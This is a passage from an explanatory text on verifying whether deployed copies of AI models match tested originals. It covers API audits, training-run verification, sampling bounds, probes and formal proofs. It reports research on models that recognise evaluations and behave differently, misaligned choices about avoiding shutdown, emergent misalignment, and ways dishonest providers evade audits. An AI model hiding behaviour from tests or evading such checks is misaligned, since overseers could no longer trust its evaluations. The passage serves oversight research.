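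In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services from nine companies, all offering one of four Llama models. They accepted a service if its replies matched Meta's published weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Eleven failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, was. Its replies varied less than they should have, so a changed setting for random word choice might explain the gap without any change in the weights. (One of the three researchers co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. They disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.)

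As with any finite set of tests, a pass is weaker evidence that two models match than a failure is that they differ. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial services claiming to offer well-known models, and warns that a pass does not guarantee that a service is providing the model it claims to offer.

### Cheating and honest changes

A dishonest provider can try to pass the audit without running the right model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) explains that if the audit uses unusual prompts, the provider can recognise them and send only those to the real model. The provider can also send just a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. If it replaces 10% of its replies, an auditor who collects 200 will have about 20 from the cheaper model and won't know which they are. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this by scoring how unlikely each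 reply is under the claimed model. An honest change of settings tends to shift the scores of all replies together, whereas a substitute model produces some replies that look odd under any setting.

A test can also wrongly flag an honest provider. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited programming assistants whose provider had changed only permitted settings, such as the system prompt. When an honest service switched off Qwen3.5-27B's step-by-step reasoning, Model Equality Testing flagged it as using the wrong model every time. Collecting more replies makes such false alarms more likely, because a larger sample makes any real difference easier to detect, including a permitted one.

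*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid this by comparing which software tools a model chooses instead of what it writes. The test detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested and wrongly flagged honest services with altered system prompts only 7% of the time. But when Lu and colleagues rebuilt AgentProv from its description, their version wrongly flagged 20% of honest services even when those services used their default settings.

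The results for altered weights are more worrying for safety. Lu and colleagues included a version of Qwen3.5-27B with its refusals removed. On ordinary programming tasks, some permitted changes of settings changed the assistant's behaviour more than removing the refusals did. After they recalibrated Model Equality Testing to accept every permitted setting, it did worse than chance at distinguishing this version from the original. A model without refusals probably writes much the same code and encyclopaedia text as the original, so an audit meant to support a safety verdict should include harmful requests.

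Lu and colleagues' method starts with a list of permitted settings. The auditor runs the claimed model under each one and collects several kinds of evidence, such as the assistant's working habits and its answers to separate test questions. The service fails the audit only if the evidence rules out every setting on the list. This keeps the false accusation rate below a chosen limit, provided an honest service uses the same listed setting throughout the audit. At a false accusation rate of 1%, the method caught 97% of substitute models on average. It often missed models made by blending a little of an older version's weights into the claimed model.

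A service that passes is probably running the right weights under some permitted setting. But a lot can depend on the system prompt, as it did for the model with a preference for owls, so a safety verdict applies to the service only if the testers also tested the setting it uses.

### Replaying a reply

An auditor can check a reply much more precisely with a trusted copy of the weights and the random seed used to generate the reply. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that many serving programs pick each token by adding a random number to every token's score and taking the highest total. The same seed gives the auditor the same random numbers. The auditor feeds the finished reply through the trusted copy, works out which token it would have picked at each point, and measures how far the total for the service's token falls below the total for that pick.

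Rounding differs between processors, so the two picks can disagree when two totals are nearly tied. But in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the rest typically had only two or three alternatives. The method detected a model with its weights cut to 4 bits almost perfectly from 300 tokens, while subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. It also caught a simulated fault that disrupted word choice for only 1% of tokens, so a company could use it to look for serving faults like Anthropic's.

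The auditor needs the weights, so most customers of closed models can't do this check. Differences between processors can also hide small changes. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted replies from several kinds of hardware, their standard score could not reliably distinguish a sampling temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 for one model with 30 billion weights.

They also developed a version in which the provider sends a compressed record of the model's activations. It can detect 4-bit weights from only two tokens, but it doesn't show that the model wrote the reply, because a provider could run the real model over any text and send the resulting activations.

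A cryptographic proof could in principle show that a service did the calculation correctly without revealing the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to produce such a proof for one token from a 7-billion-weight model.

### Checking the training data

None of these checks can approve a retrained replica or a descendant, because its weights really are different. An auditor can still check whether the developer trained it as claimed. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, propose a procedure in which the developer hands over the training data, the code and the weights saved at regular intervals. The auditor then takes four steps:

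1. Hash the training data, together with a number the developer chose, to obtain the seed. Check that this seed produces the reported starting weights and data order. A developer who changes one item of data gets a different seed, which makes it very hard to invent a false dataset that fits the finished weights.
2. Test whether each saved version remembers the data it has supposedly just seen. A model temporarily does better on recent training text than on similar text it has never seen, and this advantage should jump at the right point in the record.
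3. Look for unusually large changes in the weights between one saved version and the next, which can reveal hidden data or a switch to another training run.
4. Repeat the training for any suspicious stretch and compare the result with the reported weights, allowing for rounding.

If the auditor uses 1% of the data in the second step, the new tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. Repeating suspicious stretches of training takes more. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the tests detected a record that combined two runs and a developer who had secretly left out some of the declared data.

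The procedure can't reliably detect a modest amount of extra training data, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. A developer could use this gap to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase triggers. The procedure also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts, because nobody knows the data in advance. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, so the procedure leaves out a stage that strongly affects which requests the model refuses.

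### Repeating a training run exactly

Even a perfect check of the data would show only that the developer followed the training recipe. Chang and colleagues found that two models trained with the same recipe and seed can have different weak points. Srivastava and colleagues remove the cause of this difference by letting an auditor reproduce the trainer's rounding.

The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's results to 32 bits. The rounding removes most differences between processors' results, but not when a result falls close to the boundary between rounding up and down. With rounding to whole numbers, for example, a trainer's 2.4999 would become 2 while an auditor's 2.5001 would become 3. The trainer therefore keeps a log of rounding directions, and the auditor follows it in such cases. In the experiments, the auditor needed the log for only about 20 to 25 numbers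 per training step.

Both parties regularly hash their weights and combine the hashes into a single one. If the combined hashes match, so do the weights at every recorded point. If they don't, the parties find the first interval where their records differ, and a judge has to repeat only that interval.

Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical weights on three types of graphics processor, both when training an image classifier from scratch and when training GPT-2 further. Training took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log is the bigger burden, taking about 96 megabytes per step for the image classifier even when compressed, or roughly 7.5 terabytes over the run's 78,000 steps. The auditor also needs access to the data and weights. A dishonest trainer could tamper with the log to choose among slightly different models, although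 Srivastava and colleagues argue that this affects too few numbers to leave much room for an attack.

If a laboratory had trained its original model this way and kept the log, it could rerun the training to recover the lost weights bit for bit and confirm the match with a hash. Without the log, an auditor can't reconstruct the rounding decisions.

### Finding the first disputed step

*Verde* describes how a client with little computing power can check a training run by hiring two companies to carry it out independently. If they return the same weights, the client accepts them. If not, the client or another referee looks for the first point where the two runs differ.

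Suppose the run has 8,000 steps. Each company first sends hashes of its weights at 20 evenly spaced points. The referee finds the first mismatch, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The companies repeat those steps and send 20 more hashes, which narrows it to 20 steps, and a third round identifies a single step. The companies then send hashes of every operation within that step. The referee finds the first operation where both companies started with the same numbers but reported different results, and recalculates only that operation. With 20 hashes per round, each company repeats less than 6% of its training.

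This works only if two honest companies always get the same result. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a library, RepOps, that makes every processor add numbers in the same order, so nobody needs a rounding log. With RepOps, training a 1-billion-weight Llama model took 67% longer on a fast processor and 374% longer on an older one. The client also pays for the whole run at least twice, but Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof would cost at least 10,000 times as much as the training itself.

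At least one of the companies must be honest, because if both submit the same false result, there is no dispute to investigate. RepOps also supports only single-processor runs with 32-bit numbers, whereas developers train the largest models on thousands of processors, usually with fewer bits per number.

### Approving a design and checking each aircraft

Aviation regulators face a similar problem, because they can't put every airliner through a full programme of test flights. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first approves a design by issuing a type certificate. Each aircraft built to that design then needs its own airworthiness certificate, which the FAA issues if the aircraft conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. Owners need approval for major changes to an aircraft, and a sufficiently extensive redesign needs a new type certificate.

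For exact copies of an AI model, comparing hashes serves as a conformity check, and a more reliable one than any inspection of an aircraft. The analogy with aircraft fails for retrained replicas. Two wings from one factory are never identical, but engineers know how far a part can depart from the drawings before it becomes unsafe. Nobody has a comparable tolerance for the weights of a neural network. A training setup is therefore a poor equivalent of an approved aircraft design, even if an auditor can prove that the developer followed it exactly.

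AI regulators also have to decide when a change is large enough to create a new model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, a broad class that includes chat models, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of a fixed legal threshold instead. That threshold is 10²⁵ operations if the original belongs to the most powerful class, which the law presumes to carry systemic risk, and 10²³ otherwise. Further training by the original developer after the main pretraining run generally doesn't create a new model.

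The rule determines who has legal duties, and computing is easier to measure than changes in behaviour. But the amount of computing used is a poor guide to whether old test results still hold. The hospital's version of the laboratory's chat model would fall far below the one-third threshold. So would Qwen3-235B after 40 steps of training on insecure code, which were enough to make it broadly misaligned. The lab could also retrain its own model to be much less cautious without creating a new model under the guidelines.

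### When the first verdict was wrong

Baker and colleagues separate whether a model meets a technical rule from whether the rule achieves its purpose. An auditor may prove that a model scored below a limit on a test for dangerous skills, but the test may have measured those skills badly. Proving that a copy has the same weights wouldn't correct that mistake.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The FAA had approved the design with this software included, so checking more aircraft against the design would not have exposed the danger.

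The same can happen with a chat model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. If the fault lies in the weights, every exact copy has it, and hashing the copies can't reveal it. But once somebody discovers the fault, the operator can use the recorded hashes to find every copy that needs to be withdrawn, much as regulators grounded the whole 737 MAX fleet after the second crash.

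## Checking the values of a copy that differs from the original

A retrained replica or a descendant fails a hash comparison even if it has exactly the same values as the original. To check its values, someone has to study the new model itself, usually starting with a sample of its behaviour. One sample of replies covers every exact copy in the same context, but with replicas a tester also has to decide how many models to sample.

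### Sampling replies and sampling models

For a single model, the earlier 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. After 3,000 trials without a failure, that bound is 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million runs. Lowering it to ten in a million would take 300,000 trials without a failure.

A different calculation applies to the training setup that produced the model. Call a replica sound if it meets the tester's standard, and let *q* be the share of unsound replicas that the setup would produce over many runs. The chance that *k* replicas are all sound is (1 − *q*)ᵏ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound

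*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*).

| Replicas tested, all of them sound | Largest share of unsound replicas still possible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

More trials on one replica don't improve this second bound. Suppose a setup produces unsound models 40% of the time and the lab happens to get a sound one. Ten million more trials would make the lab more confident that this model is sound, but it would have passed them just as easily if the setup produced unsound models 5% or 80% of the time.

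The same problem affects estimates of an average. If a tester runs *n* trials on each of *k* replicas, the standard error of the setup's average failure rate is

√(*s*²/*k* + *t*²/(*kn*)),

where *s* is the standard deviation between replicas and *t* is the standard deviation between trials on one replica. Suppose replicas fail 10% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between them. Ten thousand trials on one replica give a standard error of about 2 points, nearly all of it due to which replica the tester happened to get. A thousand trials on each of ten replicas give 0.7 points for the same number of trials.

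The table assumes that the tester can identify a sound replica with certainty. In practice, the tester might define "sound" as a failure rate below 0.1% and pass any replica with 3,000 clean trials. An unsound replica then has up to a 5% chance of passing, so the tester must divide each bound by 0.95. The bound rises only to 5.2% with 59 replicas but to 100% with one, so testing a single replica rules out nothing about the setup at this level of confidence.

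Prior evidence that a setup is uniform can lower the bound without more training. Suppose 20 replicas from a similar setup were all sound. If the tester counts each as equal to a replica from the new setup, one new sound replica brings the total to 21 and the bound to 13%. If the tester counts each old replica as half, the total is 11 and the bound is 24%. The tester has to judge how much to count them, based on how alike the setups are and how much the property usually varies. The retrained models in Chang and colleagues' study shared only some of their weak points, which is a reason for caution when the property is resistance to jailbreaks.

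Few laboratories could afford to pretrain a large chat model 59 times. Post-training many siblings from one base model would be easier, but the resulting bound would apply only to further siblings from that base.

### Independent trials and representative inputs

Both bounds need independent samples. Suppose 3,000 trials consist of 30 requests, each reworded 100 times. If the outcomes for different wordings of one request have a correlation of 0.5, the trials are worth roughly as much as

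3,000/(1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 59

independent ones. A clean result then supports a limit of about 5%, 50 times higher than the tester might have claimed.

Replicas can be an unfair sample too. A developer might train eight models, discard five that behave badly and present the three sound ones. The bound of 63% would then be wrong, because it holds only if the tester sees every run or a random selection of them. It also covers only future replicas from the same setup, and updating the training software, as Tang and colleagues did, may change that setup.

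The test inputs have to resemble those the model will receive in use. If a hospital's staff write in abbreviations and the tester writes in full sentences, the limit applies only to full sentences.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A tester who sees no failures can still learn from how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each query produces an unwanted behaviour, either from the model's word probabilities or by sending the same query many times. Of two queries that have never produced a harmful answer, one may have a one in a million chance of doing so and the other a one in ten thousand chance.

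The highest of these probabilities tends to grow predictably with the number of queries. Let *Q*(*n*) be the threshold such that only one query in *n* has a higher probability. Jones and colleagues found that −log *Q*(*n*) falls roughly as a power of *n*, so they fit that curve to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extend it to larger *n*.

For example, suppose the top 1% of queries have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the top 0.1% have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as *n* grows tenfold. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, it will be about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst query in a deployment of 100,000 would then produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, even though a test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown nothing.

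Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models with requests for help making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it gives the developer false reassurance.

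They also wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points when no prompt in the small test had pushed that probability above 50%. This experiment is directly relevant to exact copies because operators give copies many different instructions.

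The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while a popular chat model may need forecasts a million times larger. The forecast also applies to only one set of weights. A replica trained from a new seed can have a different worst query, so the tester has to measure its probabilities again.

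### When a model recognises the test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind each record was. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

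The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family scored highest. Some of the signal comes from the writing style of the model that produced the record. In one experiment, all the judges found Claude's conversations more like real use than GPT's or Gemini's, so a careless choice of records can change which model seems best at recognising tests.

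A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* therefore distinguishes prompted from unprompted awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI results for two successive Claude models that show the two can move in opposite directions. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Counting unprompted mentions gives only a minimum for how often a model notices a test. The same is true of the roughly 9% of transcripts that *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports for one evaluation of Opus 4.7.

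A sampling bound could be much weaker if the model recognises tests. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 45.5% of 3,000 tests, only the other 1,635 are evidence about its conduct in real use, and the limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.18%. If it recognises 99%, only 30 useful tests remain and the limit is about 10%. If it recognises all of them, the tests put no limit on its failure rate. These figures also assume that the unrecognised tests are typical of real use.

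Models don't always behave better when they recognize a test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) compared cases where Qwen3-32B thought a user was testing its ability with cases where it thought the user was testing its limits. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the test was about ability. When they inserted one thought or the other into its reasoning, 10 of 11 insertions changed compliance in the expected direction. Donnelly and colleagues also cite a study in which adding or removing such thoughts had at most small effects, so the size of the problem probably varies between models and tests.

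Further training may make a copy better at recognizing when it is being tested. Its results could then improve while its values stay the same or get worse, and a tester could mistake the improvement for a change in values.

### Moving a detector to another model

Inspecting a model's activations might avoid this problem, because activations may be harder to disguise than answers. The simplest detector is a linear probe, which calculates a score **w** · **x** + *b* from the activations **x** at one layer. Researchers fit **w** and *b* to labeled examples. If a probe built on the original also works on its relatives, an auditor can reuse it without collecting new labels.

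Probes trained on a base model worked well for detecting harmful requests in its descendants. Tsatsos (2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*) trained probes on four base models and applied each one unchanged to two descendants. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main set of prompts and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set.

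If the direction had only turned by an angle *θ*, the old probe's gap between safe and unsafe requests would shrink to cos *θ* of its original size. For the DeepSeek descendants, that would be 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98% of the gap. A somewhat smaller gap does little harm to the AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the requests.

However, these probes reveal little about values. They detect whether a request looks harmful, but a model can recognize that and still help. They also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded alarming. An auditor could use such a probe to check that the hospital's version still distinguishes dangerous requests from safe ones, but would need other evidence of how it responds to them.

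Models trained from different starting weights pose a harder problem, because the same list position can mean something different in each. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, replace each list of activations with its angles to a fixed set of 300 or 600 examples, called anchors. The angle between lists **u** and **v** is

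arccos(**u** · **v** / (|**u**| |**v**|)).

Every model processes the same anchors, so the first angle always refers to the first anchor, even if the models differ in size. Rotating a model's whole activation space would not change the angles.

On average, a probe trained on one model's angles kept at least 85% of its above-chance performance on another model, but the results depended heavily on the task. Probes that predicted the correct answers to general exam questions lost almost nothing, with an AUROC of 0.962 on the same model and 0.959 on others. On TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, the AUROC fell from 0.891 to 0.725, a loss of more than 40% of above-chance performance. Most of the models came from different developers, so two replicas of one training setup might be easier to match.

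Detectors did much worse at catching a model that recognised a test without saying so, which is what an auditor would most need them to do. To get labelled examples, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign § to its answer when it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then applied detectors built on the original Qwen model to the activations before the sign.

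The best of ten linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. The best version of a method that translates activations into likely words reached 0.717. A copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations reached 0.632. On one of the four sets, none of the three methods could be distinguished from guessing.

The further training may have moved the relevant activations, or the detectors may never have tracked silent recognition well. The sign is also an imperfect label. The model added it to 99.7% of its answers on a standard exam but to only 5% on a set of harmful requests, so it mainly marks questions that look like an exam. Still, an auditor who runs an old detector on a descendant and gets no detections can't yet conclude that the descendant lacks what the detector was meant to find.

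### A borrowed direction for misalignment

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported a more promising result for auditors. They compared models that had become broadly misaligned after training on different kinds of harmful advice. For each model, they subtracted its average activations on good answers from its average activations on bad ones. The resulting directions were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Removing one model's direction from another model's activations also made the second model behave better. If such a direction were universal, an auditor could extract it from one bad model and look for it in every related model.

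*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim on more varied training data. It found a similarity of 0.77 between a version of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct trained on bad medical advice and one trained on bad financial advice, but −0.04 between the medical version and one trained on insecure code.

They then removed each direction from the medical version. If **v** is a direction of length 1, removing it turns the activations **x** into **x** − (**x** · **v**)**v**.

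| Direction removed from the medical version | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| Its own | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code version's | 15.28% |

Using the borrowed direction more than tripled the misalignment it was supposed to reduce, even though both versions came from the same starting model. This may be because the direction contained activity that was suppressing the medical version's bad behaviour. The result comes from a single pair of models at one layer, but it shows that the method isn't safe to apply untested.

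Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components instead of a shared direction. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. In each version, they ranked 368 attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between words) by how much they contributed to that version's misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five in all three versions. If the rankings were random, the three top fives would have about 0.001 heads in common on average.

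Restoring the original model's output in each version's top five heads cut misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing random heads had much less effect. But each rate comes from only nine prompts, with 16 answers per prompt.

The studies' results may differ because of the type of training data. All three of Haseeb and Tahir's datasets consist of people asking for advice, as do the medical and financial datasets for which Li and colleagues found similar directions. The directions were no longer similar when the training data was code. Siblings may therefore share internal signs of misalignment if they went wrong in similar ways, but an auditor who doesn't know how a copy might have gone wrong can't count on this. Haseeb and Tahir also note that they did not repeat the training with other seeds or test other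 designs, so their result doesn't extend to retrained replicas.

### Comparing a model with its descendant

An auditor who has both the original and its descendant can look for whatever changed between them. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, did this at OpenAI with GPT-4o and versions of it trained on bad advice or insecure code. Their method has four steps:

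1. Train a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks activations down into many separate features, each of which is active only occasionally. Theirs had 2.1 million features.
2. Give both models the same prompts and calculate how much each feature's average activity rose after the further training.
3. Take the 1,000 features that rose most. Strengthen each one in the original to see whether it starts to misbehave, and weaken the strongest candidates in the descendants to see whether they stop.
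4. Interpret the features that pass this test by reading the texts that activate them most.

Ten features passed. The researchers named the most important one the "toxic persona", and it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Among the models they examined, its activity rose more in every misaligned descendant than in any aligned one.

The feature sometimes became more active before the behavioural tests detected a problem. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training data, its activity rose noticeably with only 5% incorrect data, while the descendants still scored 0% on the misalignment tests. The tests detected a problem only at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. A similar comparison could therefore be a useful check on the hospital's version, even if that version passes every behavioural test.

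Finding an unknown fault would be harder, because Wang and colleagues already knew what bad behaviour to look for and had prompts that produced it. When they ranked the features without those prompts, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise its importance. They also studied brief further training on narrow data, which leaves most of the model unchanged. After long post-training, an auditor might need a crosscoder, which learns a shared set of features for two models.

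The descendant's training data can help an auditor choose what to test before running the descendant. In the work on emergent misalignment, Li and colleagues measured how far each test prompt lay from the harmful training data in the original model's activations. The descendant's answers tended to be more harmful on prompts closer to that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. For the hospital's version, it would be sensible to start with prompts that resemble clinical paperwork.

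### What formal verification can prove

A mathematical proof would remove the doubts about sampling and recognition. Consider a tiny network with one input *x* between 0 and 1 and the output

max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 0.5).

An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6. A quick method is to calculate a range for each term. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the output lies between −0.5 and 1. This range is correct but too wide to prove the claim.

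The engineer can get an exact answer by splitting the problem into two cases. If *x* is at most 0.5, the second term is 0 and the output is *x*. If *x* is greater than 0.5, the output is *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. The output is at most 0.5 in both cases, so the claim holds. But each unit can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Proof software avoids checking most of them by combining loose ranges with selective splitting, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of units.

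In a well-known success from 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to study 45 networks of that size, designed to help drones avoid collisions. Each had 300 hidden units and took five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft. The researchers proved, for example, that the networks they checked never output an all-clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. For some other properties, the program found a violation or ran out of time.

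Later tools can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, but they typically prove only that very small changes to one picture don't change its label. They can't yet handle leading chat models, which have vastly more weights and take long texts as inputs.

A proof about one network doesn't carry over to a replica, but if the copy differs only slightly, it is possible to bound how far its values are from the original's. Suppose an engineer rounds the weights of one layer and no weight changes by more than 0.0001. If each unit has 100 inputs between 0 and 1, its total can change by at most 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, whatever the inputs are. Brandon Paulsen and colleagues used a refined version of this method in 2020 to bound the difference between a small network and its rounded copy. Retrained replicas usually have very different weights, so such bounds would be too loose to be useful.

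Even with larger computers, someone would still have to decide what to prove. The drones' requirement is a statement about five numbers and a choice of advice, but there is no agreed way to state "the model has good values" as precisely. Even a narrower requirement, such as "the model never deceives the user", would need mathematical definitions of what is true, what the model takes to be true and what the user will believe after reading the reply. People also disagree about particular cases, such as whether a model should explain how nerve agents affect the body, which might help a doctor or a poisoner.

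An engineer could instead require that a second model, acting as a judge, never rate a reply as harmful. This requirement is mathematically precise, but it replaces the disputed concept of harm with the judge's ratings. Judges such as WildGuard make many errors, so a proof based on one could certify a model that does harm in ways the judge doesn't detect.

A verifier can also avoid defining good values by proving that a copy stays close to the original. The proof might have to show that, for any context up to a certain length, the probabilities the two models give to any reply differ by at most a set amount. This requirement is formally precise, but nobody can prove that two large chat models with substantially different weights meet it.
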